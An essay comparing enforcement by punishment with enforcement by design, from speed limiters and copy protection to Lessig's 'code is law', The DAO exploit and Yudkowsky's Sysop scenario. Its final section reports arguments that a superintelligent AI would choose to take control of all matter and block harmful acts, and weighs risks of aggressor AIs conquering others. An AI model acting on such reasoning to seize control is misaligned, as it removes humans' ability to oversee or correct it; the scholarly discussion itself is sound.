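# Making Harmful Acts Impossible or Punishing Them Afterwards

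## Blocking an act and punishing it

Rule-makers can enforce a rule by punishing whoever breaks it, using police, courts and fines, or by making it impossible to break, using locks, fences and passwords. Legal scholars have taken a growing interest in the second, preventive approach since the 1990s, because cars, phones and music players now contain computers that manufacturers can program not to carry out forbidden acts. Examples range from speed limiters and copyright locks to a speculative case, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sysop scenario, in which a superintelligence runs the computers that a whole population lives on and refuses to carry out harmful acts.

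On a road with a limit of 70 miles an hour, the state can leave drivers able to exceed the limit and fine those the police catch. The fine is a *sanction*, a penalty imposed after someone breaks a rule. The state hopes for *deterrence*, which means preventing acts by threatening a sanction. The state can instead require every car to carry a limiter, a device that keeps the engine from pushing the car past 70. This is *blocking*, which means enforcing a rule by making the forbidden act impossible, or nearly so, before anyone commits it.

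The same choice arises in computer systems. A hospital that wants to keep nurses out of the records of patients they are not treating can log every file a nurse opens and discipline anyone who had no reason to look. It can also set permissions so that nurses cannot open those records.

### What each method needs in order to work

A speeding fine comes after the act, but the threat of one may deter a driver beforehand, who is weighing the penalty against the time saved. A speed limiter acts during the attempt, keeping the car from going faster when the driver presses the pedal, even if the driver still wants to speed.

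The two methods also need different information. To fine a driver fairly, the state has to establish who was at the wheel, how fast the car was going and whether there was an excuse, and it can take months and hear witnesses to do so. A block has to rely on whatever data the device holds at that moment. A limiter fixed at 70 needs only the car's speed, but one that kept to 30 in a village would also need the car's position or a signal from the roadside. In the law-review article *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Michael Rich describes technology that lets cars communicate with roadside devices, and notes that it could in theory stop drivers from speeding, running red lights or tailgating. The hospital's software has a user name and a list of permissions, but it has no record that the nurse is covering for a sick colleague unless somebody has entered it.

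The police fine the drivers they catch speeding, and occasionally someone who wasn't. A speed limiter applies to everyone who drives a car fitted with one, including those who would never have gone above 70 and may never notice it. It also adds costs for carmakers, who have broken no rule.

The deepest difference is that only punishment relies on people understanding a rule. The legal philosopher William Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, describes law as a way of communicating with people's practical reason. It sets standards, announces them along with the penalties for breaking them, and relies on people to adjust what they do. This assumes that people can understand a rule, deliberate about it and control their conduct accordingly. Lucy gives the comic example of a man who commands the trees in his garden, which can do none of these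 things, to drop their leaves on 14 October. Lawmakers must also avoid rules that are secret, retrospective, contradictory or impossible to obey, because nobody can follow them. Design doesn't have to meet any of these requirements, though a designer may happen to find them useful. For example, a speed limiter works just as well on a driver who has never heard of the speed limit.

### The arithmetic of a threat

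The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an article that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that people decide about crime as they decide about anything else: a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from the other uses of his time. Two quantities under the state's control enter into that decision, the probability of conviction, *p*, and the size of the punishment, *f*. At its simplest,

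expected sanction = *p* × *f*.

Another economist, George Stigler (1974), calculates in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a one-in-ten chance of conviction and a $1,000 fine give an expected sanction of $100. A driver who values speeding at $60 will then keep to the limit, while one who values it at $150 will speed and pay the fine about one time in ten.

The product is a shorthand for something slightly longer. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

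*EU* = *p* *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) *U*(*Y*),

where *Y* is what the offender gains and *U* measures how much he values an outcome. If he cares only about the average result and is indifferent to risk, *U* drops out and the expression shrinks to *Y* − *pf*, so that he offends whenever his gain exceeds the expected sanction. For such a person a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine is no different from a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine. It is much cheaper for the state, though, because catching people takes police and courts. Becker points out that, on this assumption, the state would do best to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously.

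States have reasons not to make punishments as severe as possible. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the likelihood of punishment affects offending more than changing its severity, which in his model means that offenders have a taste for risk. Stigler adds that worse crimes need harsher penalties. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take $5,000. Making punishment certain is also impractical. Stigler notes that with enough policemen the state could identify almost every speeding car, but the expense would be enormous, and a society enforces its rules only to the degree that it thinks it can afford. Some speeding will therefore occur under any system that relies on fines.

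Becker's equation has no term for a speed limiter, which removes the chance to obtain the gain *Y* without changing the probability of conviction *p* or the punishment *f*. Unlike the cost of punishment, the cost of limiters doesn't depend on how many drivers want to speed, because the state or the buyer pays for a device in every car.

### Two names for blocking

Rich calls this kind of government mandate an *impossibility structure*, which he defines as government action intended to make it effectively impossible for individuals to engage in conduct the law forbids. He attaches three conditions.

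Government has to be behind an impossibility structure, although it may act indirectly. In Rich's example, it could require a speed device in every new car or withhold funding from carmakers that leave the device out. A homeowner who puts bars on her windows blocks burglars but does not create an impossibility structure. A statute requiring bars on every window would create one, and it would also cover owners who had not installed them.

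The measure must also stop the act, not merely make it unwise. Cameras at traffic lights don't make running a red light impossible, though people sometimes say they do. They can identify nearly everyone who does it, but the driver still gets across the junction and is punished afterwards. Rich has in mind a device that senses the red light and brakes the car.

Finally, an impossibility structure applies to people whom no court has singled out. An ignition interlock prevents a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. A judge who orders a convicted drunk driver to install one is using ordinary crime control, but a mandate for interlocks in all new cars is an impossibility structure. Rich argues that this difference matters because the court's finding normally justifies restricting a person's liberty, so a mandate that covers everyone needs some other justification.

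In the 1970s American regulators briefly required new cars to have an interlock that made it impossible to drive without wearing a seat belt. Drivers protested, some invoking Big Brother, and Congress forbade the regulators to require it. Rich's main example is a later project of the federal government and the car industry, the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which was meant to check every driver's blood alcohol and keep the car from starting if it was over the limit.

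Roger Brownsword, a legal theorist who worries about what happens to people's moral sense when they have no opportunity to do wrong, uses a wider term, *technological management*. In the definition that Lucy quotes, it typically involves designing products or places, or automating processes, to exclude either actions that would otherwise be subject only to rules or the people who would otherwise take part. A one-way barrier excludes an action, while a driverless train excludes a driver who might ignore a signal. The term applies well beyond government and crime, and Lucy's examples include software that does not run until the user accepts the terms and conditions. The idea is close to that of Lawrence Lessig, another legal scholar, who counts built design as one of four things that regulate conduct, alongside law, social norms and markets.

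### Measures that look like blocking

Several familiar measures act before an offence, or involve equipment, without making the offence impossible.

Some measures make a harmful act more difficult or more expensive. The police may close a few streets to make it harder for men to cruise for prostitutes. A treasury may complicate the design of its banknotes, which in Stigler's terms increases the counterfeiter's cost of production. Criminologists call this approach situational crime prevention. It assumes that the offender can still be persuaded that the crime is not worth the trouble.

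A nudge is gentler than blocking or punishing. The Cato Institute's *Some Noodging About Nudging* quotes the definition by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word: a nudge is any aspect of the way a choice is laid out that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". A chime that sounds when the car passes 70 is a nudge, because the driver can ignore it and suffer only the annoyance. *The Forms and Limits of Choice Architecture as a Tool of Government* (2016) classes nudging as one of several techniques of control by design. People easily confuse it with blocking because both work by shaping the surroundings, but a nudge leaves every option open.

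A driving licence determines who may drive, and the law enforces that rule through penalties. Licensing can resemble a barrier because it grants permission in advance, but a person without a licence can still drive and faces a penalty if the police stop him. A car that started only after reading a valid licence card would be a block.

Surveillance, such as the camera at the traffic light, is a form of deterrence because it raises *p*. Even if the camera caught every driver who ran the light, it would only make the sanction certain, and a driver in enough of a hurry could still choose to run the light and pay the fine.

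Imprisonment is hard to classify because it is a punishment that also blocks acts while it lasts. Becker observes that offenders cannot commit offences while they are in prison, though this holds only for offences against people outside it. Prison differs from a limiter because it follows a trial for something the prisoner has already done. It also stops him from doing nearly everything, including lawful acts, while a limiter stops one thing.

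### Pure cases and real barriers

Blocking and sanctioning are ideal types, pure cases that are useful for comparison but that real arrangements only approach. Hardly any barrier is absolute. A mechanic can remove a limiter, and a nurse can borrow a colleague's password. Rich's definition allows for this by requiring only that the act be "effectively" impossible. Brownsword likewise expects whoever runs a control system to keep checking whether it produces the intended behaviour and to repair it when it does not.

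Many real barriers also depend on a sanction. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American statute, makes it a crime to create software that gets around copy protection. According to Rich, this makes it effectively impossible for the average consumer to share copyrighted material illegally. A skilled programmer can still defeat many of the locks. The locks stop most people, and the threat of prosecution is meant to deter the few who could write a tool and give it to everyone else. A law requiring limiters would likewise need a penalty for tampering.

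For these reasons, some scholars doubt that the difference is one of kind. Danny Rosenthal argues that impossibility structures are only a stronger version of the measures that make crime harder. Rich replies that under ordinary crime control people "shouldn't" do something, while under an impossibility structure they "can't". Classification is untidy in practice. Rich uses the steering-column lock as an example of a measure that merely makes theft more difficult, whereas Lucy lists vehicle immobilisers, along with fences and safes, as old examples of technological management.

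Rosenthal seems right that devices differ by degree, since locks range from flimsy to nearly unbreakable. But Rich seems right about the people who face them. A thief who decides that a lock would take too long to open has chosen not to steal, much as he would if the thought of prison put him off. A thief who works at the lock all night and fails has made no such choice. The same lock may only slow a locksmith down but stop everybody else. Whether a measure blocks an act therefore depends on who attempts it and what tools and how much time they have, and it may no longer block the same people once better tools are available.

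### Older versions of the idea

The preference for prevention is much older than the computer. The English jurist William Blackstone, in the fourth volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), ranked preventive justice above punishing justice on grounds of reason, humanity and sound policy. His chief instrument was a pledge of money, which a magistrate could demand from someone he had good reason to expect trouble from. Friends often stood surety, and the person forfeited the money if he broke the peace. This was a sanction fixed in advance rather than a barrier. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had heard Blackstone lecture at Oxford, came nearer to blocking. The last part of his *Principles of Penal Law*, in the posthumous *Works of Jeremy Bentham*, deals with "indirect means of preventing crimes". Bentham reasoned that an act requires the will, the knowledge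 and the power to do it, and that a legislator can work on any of them. Taking away the physical power to do harm, for instance by controlling who can get poison or a coining press, is an early form of blocking, though it still needed officials and penalties to keep the goods out of the wrong hands. Much of what he proposed for will and knowledge works by informing or steering people. He developed these ideas most fully in an essay on "Indirect Legislation", which he never published. The *Editors' introduction* to a journal issue about the essay finds that he anticipated much of what behavioural economists and advocates of nudging have said since.

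## Code as law: how design regulates conduct

Bentham's legislator could take away the power to do harm only by controlling physical things, such as poisons and coining presses, but a programmer can do it by writing software. In *Code version 2.0*, Lessig (2006) argues that this makes programmers into regulators, an idea he sums up as "code is law". By code he means the software and hardware that make the internet what it is. The book revises one he published in 1999, when many enthusiasts believed that governments could not regulate life online. Lessig thought they had mistaken a feature of the early network for a permanent one. Its basic protocols carried data without recording who had sent it or what it contained, so officials had trouble finding anyone to punish. But people had written those protocols, and people could add others that recorded this information.

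### Four constraints on a smoker

Lessig describes four constraints on someone who wants to smoke: law, social norms, the market and what he calls architecture, meaning the way things are built. When he wrote, American shops could not legally sell cigarettes to anyone under 18, and nobody could legally smoke on an aeroplane. Social norms, the unwritten rules that friends and strangers enforce, affected smokers more. A smoker would ask permission before lighting up in a private car but not at a picnic. The market limits smoking through price. Architecture includes the design of the cigarette itself. Treating tobacco with nicotine makes it harder to give up, and a strong smell limits where people can smoke without trouble.

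A smoker may face punishment, disapproval, expense or physical inconvenience. Lessig calls the sum of these constraints the regulation of the smoker, and much of it comes from people who hold no public office.

A government can regulate conduct through law, social norms, markets or design. If it wants more people to wear seat belts, it can fine those who don't, pay for advertising that shames them, subsidise insurers who give belted drivers a discount, or require cars that won't start until the driver buckles up, as American regulators briefly did. Lessig gives the example of car radio theft. The state could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could program each radio to work in only one car. The program may well be cheaper, and it avoids a barbaric penalty for a small offence. But the cheaper option isn't always more just. Life sentences for illegal parking would cost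 almost nothing, since hardly anyone would risk one, but they would be even more barbaric than life sentences for stealing radios.

### What a programmer can do that a legislator can't

A lock or a speed limiter stops people as they try to break a rule, even if they have never heard of it. Lessig stresses that nobody has to act for the lock to work, whereas a law has no effect until police, prosecutors and courts act.

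Lessig adds that a law can constrain people before they act if they have internalized it. He says that fear of jail is not what keeps him from cheating on his taxes. An internalized law can therefore feel much like a locked door. The two differ most for people who have not internalized the law.

In *Regulation by Software*, Grimmelmann (2005) argues that this account underrates programmers because it treats software as one more kind of architecture. Software works automatically and immediately, as a wall does, but a programmer can make a rule as detailed as she likes, and running it another million times costs almost nothing. Grimmelmann imagines a virtual drinks machine that refuses any customer who has ever shaken another machine, a rule no builder could put into concrete. His distinction also answers an objection from commenters on a legal blog, according to CITP's *Regulation by Software*,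 a post on a Princeton technology-policy blog. The commenters had asked what is special about software if toothpicks and squeaky tennis shoes regulate people too.

The drawback of this precision is that software can apply rules, such as "drive no faster than 70", but not standards, such as "drive with reasonable care", which require someone to judge each case. A programmer decides every possible case when she writes the program, so the user has nobody to plead with. If she later hears of a case that changes her mind, she can only alter the program for next time. Grimmelmann also points out that two people who dislike a legal default rule can often ignore it, since courts step in only when one of them asks, whereas if they dislike what software has done, they can at best undo it. Software also breaks more suddenly than law does, because a hacker can turn it against its owner and a single wrong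 bit can stop it working.

Grimmelmann thinks software is well suited to regulating online auctions and stock exchanges, where the rules are simple and everybody wants them applied consistently.

Software can apply a rule that nobody could state. Deep Blue, the chess computer, had a predetermined reply to every position, yet its programmers could not have explained a move except by repeating millions of steps. In an earlier exercise, quoted in Boing Boing's *Is software better law than law?* (2004), Grimmelmann scored software on the tests that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set for good law. He judged software better than law at avoiding retrospective rules, contradictions and impossible demands, but worse on publicity and comprehensibility. Those two weaknesses bear on Lessig's worry about liberty, since people rarely campaign against a rule they don't know exists.

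### Rules that nobody sees being made

Before 1948, many American house deeds contained a promise not to sell to buyers of a particular race. By one estimate, such promises covered a quarter of the properties in south Chicago. After the Supreme Court ended the practice, Lessig argues, local governments got a similar result by using zoning, railway tracks and highways without easy crossings. Racial exclusion was explicit in the deeds, but the highways looked like any other roads, and people came to describe the segregation around them as a matter of choice. Officials could not lawfully have ordered this segregation, but they achieved it without political consequences.

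Lessig objects to indirect regulation when the state uses it to hide its agenda. A speed bump is indirect but not hidden, because every driver knows that somebody put it there to slow him down. Lessig fears that software makes hiding easy, because people without technical expertise mistake a program's limits for the way things are.

Private companies can also regulate conduct through code. In *On liberty in cyberspace*, Lessig cites RealJukebox, a music program that secretly searched its users' hard disks and reported back to the company. He also compares two kinds of certificate for proving one's age online, one that shows only that the holder is an adult and one that also reveals name, address and citizenship. Programmers choose which to build, and without pressure from customers or lawmakers they have little reason to choose the more private one. Lessig therefore argues that keeping government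 out of the internet would leave its regulation to whoever writes the code.

### Copy protection and fair use

Fair use, a standard in American copyright law, lets people copy without permission for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Judges apply it afterwards, weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the owner's sales. A critic who copies a paragraph can be fairly confident of winning, but a lecturer who copies a chapter has to judge whether the use is fair and accept some risk of losing.

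Film and music companies began selling works with software locks in the 1990s. A lock cannot judge a user's purpose, so it stops critics as well as pirates. Courts have faced the same problem with filters that check uploads. Anyone with enough skill could still have broken a lock and argued fair use afterwards, but the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 largely removed that option. It bans both the tools for breaking such locks and the act of breaking any lock that controls access to a work. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The judges reasoned that fair use does not guarantee anyone a copy by the method they prefer, and that a user could still point a camera at the screen.

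In a 1999 review of the first edition of Lessig's book, Mike Godwin wrote that a right to fair use does not help someone who cannot make any unauthorised copy. He also noted that a person can buy a book with cash and read it without anyone knowing, but loses that anonymity when a licensing program asks readers to identify themselves. Copyright law had never had to consider this loss.

The change also settled a question that the law had left open. While copying was difficult and hard to police, nobody had to decide whether fair use was a right or merely a tolerance for copying too minor to be worth a lawsuit. Godwin explains that Lessig calls such gaps "latent ambiguities" and wants courts to address them, if only to start a public debate. Before courts did so, the companies' engineers adopted the narrower reading, and Congress backed it with penalties.

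Congress did provide some relief. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular groups from the ban on breaking digital locks. In 2006 film professors won an exemption for classroom clips, but they had to ask in advance and as a category, whereas fair use had let each teacher act first and defend herself later. The exemptions do not cover supplying the tools to break locks. Companies could also try to use the ban against conduct far from piracy. Lessig mentions a maker of garage-door openers that sued a competitor under it and lost.

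### Opening the code

Lessig's main remedy for hidden rules is open code, his term for software whose workings an expert can inspect. He applies it to Carnivore, an FBI program for picking out one suspect's emails under a court order. He thought the aim reasonable, but the supplier kept the code secret, so officials could only ask the public to trust them. He also wants open code in electronic voting machines, or at least certification by independent inspectors. Open code limits the state more directly too, because users who can read a program can often rewrite it to remove what a government has put in.

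Publishing code shows who wrote a rule and often what the rule is, but a sufficiently complicated program can remain obscure to everyone who reads it. Deep Blue's programmers could read every line of its code and still could not say why it selected one move over another. Publication also does not help the film professor, who already knows exactly what the lock on her disc does.

### The people who can refuse

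Officials responsible for enforcing a rule may refuse to do so. Lessig gives the example of nuclear missiles, which originally relied on crews in the silos who faced a court martial if they disobeyed an order to launch. Tests showed that the crews were not fully reliable, since each launch depended on somebody's judgement. Wiring every missile to a single button on the president's desk would remove this problem, but it would also remove a check on a terrible decision. Lessig concludes that built constraints are most useful to people with unjust aims, because they no longer need anyone's loyalty.

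Ordinary criminal law gives many people the chance to refuse to enforce it. A police officer can look away, a prosecutor can drop a case and a jury can acquit. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare defendants. In the 1850s, some northern American juries would not convict people who had helped runaway slaves. If a design had prevented the thefts or escapes, these cases would never have reached a jury.

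This history can also count against the argument. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the men who had killed Emmett Till, a black teenager, and the men later described the killing in a magazine. People with discretion can use it to protect whomever they choose. Whether that does good or harm seems to depend on whether the rule is a good one, so the value of discretion depends partly on how far one trusts the legislators. Blocking still leaves some chance to refuse, because an engineer can decline to write the program. But she can do so only before it is running, and her employer needs only one willing replacement.

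### Critics of the slogan

Hetcher (2000), in *Climbing the Walls of Your Electronic Cage*, calls the claim that "code is law" extraordinary if Lessig means it literally, because most modern legal theorists hold that a rule is law only if a recognised institution has made it so. Hetcher suggests that Lessig means something closer to a law of nature for cyberspace. He also breaks Lessig's book down into thirteen propositions to separate its descriptions from its recommendations. The proposition that liberty falls as regulability, the capacity of governments to regulate, rises looks doubtful. Lessig himself wants the state to protect people from programs like RealJukebox by treating their personal data as property, which would be more regulation in the service of liberty.

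Godwin found the word "code" slippery because Lessig stretches it to cover bicycle locks, but he thought Lessig's argument survived. He disagreed more seriously about how to keep pornography from children. Lessig preferred a law that zoned the internet, so that sites turned away users whom the system identified as minors. Such a system can also exclude other groups, such as Iranians. Lessig argued that people know when a site turns them away, whereas filtering software can remove material without anyone noticing. Godwin replied that a designer could hide a zone or make a filter announce itself. This seems right, and if so, designers choose whether either method is secret, and lawmakers could forbid the secrecy without giving up zoning or filtering.

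Libertarians objected on different grounds. One businessman wrote to a magazine that had printed an essay of Lessig's to say that he would take programmers over people with guns and badges any time. Ten years after the first edition, Cato Unbound's *What Larry Didn't Get* (2009) brought Lessig together with his critics. The journalist Declan McCullagh agreed that design matters but doubted that Congress would improve it, given its record on spam and surveillance. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that events had refuted the book's prediction that code left to itself would become a perfect tool of control. AOL had opened its closed service, people copied music freely, and sellers were giving up copy protection. Thierer also said that customers can leave a program they dislike but cannot opt out of a law.

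Lessig replied that the worst had not happened partly because campaigners had fought it, as the book had urged. He conceded that he had been wrong about particular technologies, such as digital certificates, but insisted that websites and governments could now find out far more about who was doing what online than they could in 1995. He said that whether law or code constrains people more should be studied case by case. The code of the virtual world Second Life stops a player from taking another player's sceptre, whatever the law on theft. Hackers can break most locks, but most people live as the code permits, much as cows stay behind a thin wire fence. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, another contributor to Cato Unbound, added that people come to depend on a few convenient platforms, and governments can then put pressure on the companies that run them. Thailand had blocked YouTube over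 videos mocking its king until the company agreed to keep them from Thai viewers.

Thierer's evidence about music was good, and record companies did largely abandon locks on downloads, but sellers of films and e-books kept theirs. His argument that users can leave is strongest where a rival is easy to switch to. Lessig had made the same point, observing that a small discussion site has less power over its members than a service that is hard to leave. Law and code may also not be alternatives. *On Software Regulation* (Wagner, 2004) treats them as complements, and copy protection fits this view because it relies on a statute.

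### The DAO

In 2016 a group of investors tried to put the idea that code is law into practice. They used Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared ledger of payments in a currency called ether and run programs known as smart contracts. The DAO was a smart contract that served as an investment fund, with no managers in the ordinary sense. It took in ether worth about $150 million. Under its published terms, the program took priority over any plain-English description of it.

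When an investor withdrew money, the program mistakenly paid out before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June somebody used a contract of his own to request the money repeatedly before the balance changed. He moved about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, into an account that the program's rules kept closed for some weeks. An anonymous letter, supposedly from him, claimed that he had done only what the code allowed and was entitled to the proceeds.

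Ethereum's developers proposed a new version of the network's software that would rewrite the ledger so that investors could recover their money. Supporters called the withdrawal theft. Opponents said that a ledger people could rewrite after a bad result was no better than an ordinary bank's. An online poll favoured the change, but the voters held only a small share of all ether. On 20 July most of the network adopted it. A minority kept running the old ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic, on which the withdrawal still stands.

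This refutes the opponents' version of the slogan, that whatever a program permits is right and final. Lessig claimed instead that code constrains people as law does and that people decide what the code will be, and the rescue supports both claims. Objections could not stop the contract from paying out, and the remedy came from changing the code. The investors had no judge to hear both sides, and some of the people who settled the dispute had money in the fund.

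### The argument since

The slogan "code is law" has reached the courts as a defence. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of a token on Mango Markets, an automated exchange, borrowed against the inflated value and left with about $110 million. He said he had used the exchange as designed. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In May 2025 the trial judge threw out the convictions, partly because prosecutors had brought some charges in the wrong district and partly because they had not proved that he told the exchange anything false. The ruling suggests that fraud, which depends on deceiving somebody, is hard to apply when the only other party is a program, but it did not establish that code is law.

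Legal theorists now dispute whether code will replace law. Lucy has written of the death of law, and Brownsword holds that technological management contains no "ought", only what people can and can't do. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, partly agree. They accept that a rule guides people only while they can break it, so a system that makes an act impossible doesn't guide the people it stops. But they argue that the law then guides whoever designs, owns, runs or profits from the system. A law requiring speed limiters, for example, would place duties on the carmaker, not the driver. States already regulate this way through safety standards for buildings and vehicles, so blocking seems less of a break with law than Lucy suggests.

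Ződi and Bódig say their account holds only as long as someone bears responsibility for what a system does to people. Some smart contracts come close to having no one responsible, because their developers have given up the power to change them. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, partly consisted of such contracts when the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts were not anyone's property, so the Treasury had no power to block them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March. Prosecutors meanwhile pursued the people behind the service. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges.

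## The Sysop scenario: rules enforced by the system everyone runs on

The program behind The DAO controlled only the money that investors had put into it, and the people who ran Ethereum could overrule it by rewriting the ledger. In the Sysop scenario nobody could overrule the system, because one AI controls the matter that everyone lives among and that many people run on. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the fullest account of the scenario and explains how to design a "Friendly AI", one that benefits people and does not harm them. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

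"Sysop" is old computing slang for "system operator", the person who runs a machine that others share. Yudkowsky's Sysop is a superintelligent AI that would run the solar system's matter much as an operating system runs a computer. He calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do whatever the inhabitants asked, even raise them to superintelligence, unless the request broke the rules that protect other citizens. It would refuse to kill somebody, to give one person more than a fair share of the solar system's resources, or to upload a person (move his mind from his brain to a computer) against his will.

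### How a harmful act fails

A program on an ordinary computer can't write to the disk directly. It sends a request, known as a system call, to the operating system, which checks whether the program has permission and then either writes the data or returns an error.

Yudkowsky compares matter to the disk. Suppose a man owns a lump of metal. He can melt it, bend it or build a boat from it, and the metal behaves normally because he isn't affecting anyone else. If he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at his neighbour's house, the attempt fails with what Yudkowsky calls an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he offers it to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

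Yudkowsky named the material SysopMatter in March 2001, during an argument on a transhumanist mailing list. He wrote that its nature would not show unless a person wanted it to or tried to "zap someone without their consent" (Yudkowsky, 2001, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*).

Whether the Sysop blocks an act depends on consent. Brian Atkins, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, explained that people could deal with one another without any risk of harm they didn't want. In *Re: Stem Cell Debate*, Atkins (2001) says the system never forces anyone to live in a particular way. A boxing match could therefore go ahead, while the same punch would fail in the street. The Sysop would have to know whether the person being hit had agreed, and Grimmelmann thought software could not make that kind of judgement. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids the difficulty by making the software a superintelligence.

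### One operating system or many

Yudkowsky developed the idea in response to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998). Most of its characters are minds running on "polises", small computers that each hold an enormous population. The polises are independent and at peace with one another. Yudkowsky thought Egan had failed to explain this peace, which a single aggressor could end.

He didn't know whether weapons or defences would win at the limits of technology, and he disliked both outcomes. If weapons win, a single hostile polis can destroy the rest. If defences win, somebody can found what he calls a hell polis, in which a ruling class creates and tortures trillions of victims behind defences nobody can break.

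He also thought that the danger would grow with the number of attempts. Suppose that each new superintelligent AI sets up a polis under rules of its own. Most of them turn out well and a few badly, until one sets out to conquer and takes everybody who isn't already behind another superintelligence's defences. Yudkowsky compares this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. If every new AI has the same independent chance *p* of being an aggressor, the chance that the first *n* are all peaceful is

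(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1%, this probability is about 37% after a hundred AIs and less than 1% after five hundred. It approaches zero as the number of AIs grows, as long as *p* does not shrink. A single system running underneath everything would avoid this repeated risk. Communities could still run their own customs on top, as "Sysop skins", but the underlying system would step in if a community tried to create and abuse a victim.

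The Sysop could turn out to be evil, just as any other AI could. Suppose that defence beats attack, and compare a thousand equal polises, each with a 1% chance of being a hell, with one Sysop that has a 1% chance of being evil. The polises produce about ten hells. The Sysop has a 99% chance of producing none and a 1% chance of producing a universal one, so the expected number of victims is the same. Yudkowsky's case for the Sysop therefore depends on the AI that takes control being better than the average of those that would come after it. He assumes that it is, because he is asking what an already Friendly AI would do.

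### Who counts as a citizen

Justin Corwin tested the scenario on the same mailing list by supposing that he wanted to simulate some minds at or slightly below the human level to settle a minor point in game theory. Most of them would get hurt, and at the end he would reclaim the matter they ran on, which would kill them. He asked whether the Sysop would return an error.

Yudkowsky asked in reply whether Corwin would like to discover that he was a model in somebody's imagination and so had no rights. He said the Sysop would not allow a simulation detailed enough to contain an actual citizen, and Corwin would have to study his problem at a higher level of abstraction. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to cause much trouble. The rule covers a mind wherever it runs, including inside somebody else's experiment. Yudkowsky applied it even to an Earth left to people who preferred to stay biological,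 where he expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence, partly so that nobody could build an AI on a home computer and torment it.

He did not say how detailed a model has to be before it becomes a citizen. That is a serious gap if consciousness has no sharp edge. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford, hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that consciousness comes in degrees. They also point out that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, would grant a little of it to extremely simple systems, though they add that the theories may be wrong. A court can fit a penalty to the seriousness of a wrong, but a system call either goes through or fails. A low threshold would make the Sysop block harmless research and games with lifelike characters, while a high one would leave some minds unprotected.

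Bostrom and Shulman would let a contented digital actor play a character in agony, as human actors do. They would not allow the performance if the actor played the part so thoroughly that a separate character formed inside its mind and really suffered. An audience might not be able to tell the two performances apart.

In *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a blogger would go further than the propositions, complaining that they adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the declaration's basic categories will no longer apply. If that is right, "citizen" may be the wrong unit for the Sysop's rules too.

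### A prediction about what an AI would choose

Yudkowsky predicted that a Friendly AI would choose to become a Sysop, given the dangers of war and hell polises. He did not propose to program it to do so, and neither he nor any other programmer would decide the matter. In his terms, the Sysop was a subgoal, something worth having only for its expected results. If somebody showed that the dangers did not exist, or that a Sysop would not help, he would lose his reason for expecting one.

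Yudkowsky also treated the usual objections as factual claims. Critics said that no single entity could be trusted with power, or that it was unsafe for everyone to depend on one system. If they were right, a Friendly AI would discover this and arrange for many independent civilisations. He doubted the claim about power because he thought that evolution had given humans their tendency to abuse it and that a designed mind need not share it.

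This reply makes the scenario hard to attack. Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, quotes Atkins as saying that the institute was trying to build a mind with a low risk of becoming unfriendly, and that such a mind, if it stayed Friendly, would not turn into anything that wasn't worth the risks. Bone called this tautological, and he had a point, since an AI defined as choosing well can't choose a bad arrangement. But the forecast that it would choose a Sysop rests on claims that people can dispute, such as the claim that aggressors will turn up sooner or later.

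### Why digital minds are hard to police

The state already has police, courts and prisons for people with bodies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how life would differ for a digital mind, meaning one that runs on a computer. Anyone with the hardware could copy it quickly and exactly. Its owner could delete it and immediately replace it with a newer model. On fast enough hardware, it might think thousands of times faster than a human, perhaps millions.

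Someone could create a digital mind, imprison it, copy it without its consent or murder it, all inside one private computer, and leave very little evidence. Stealing a program could amount to kidnapping if the program were a person. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may need something like child protective services and should be able to monitor privately owned computers.

The properties of digital minds that Bostrom and Shulman describe would weaken both fines and prison, though they do not make that case themselves. An erased victim cannot report the crime and leaves no body, so Becker's *p*, the probability of conviction, would be low. Offenders could also reduce *f*, the size of the punishment, by sending a copy of themselves with no money to commit the offence. A copy that expected to be deleted within the hour would have little to fear from a court.

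Prison would work strangely for a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain. If a court counts a ten-year sentence in years as the prisoner experiences them, the sentence ends in under four days and protects the public only for that long. If the court counts calendar years, the prisoner experiences ten thousand years in prison. A judge would also have to decide which copies of the mind to lock up.

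Bostrom and Shulman offer a partial answer to that last problem. They suggest that closely related copies might share responsibility, much as a person of sixty is responsible for what they did at thirty. This would stop offenders from escaping punishment by having a copy commit the offence. But it would also punish copies that split off before the offence, took no part in it and perhaps knew nothing about it.

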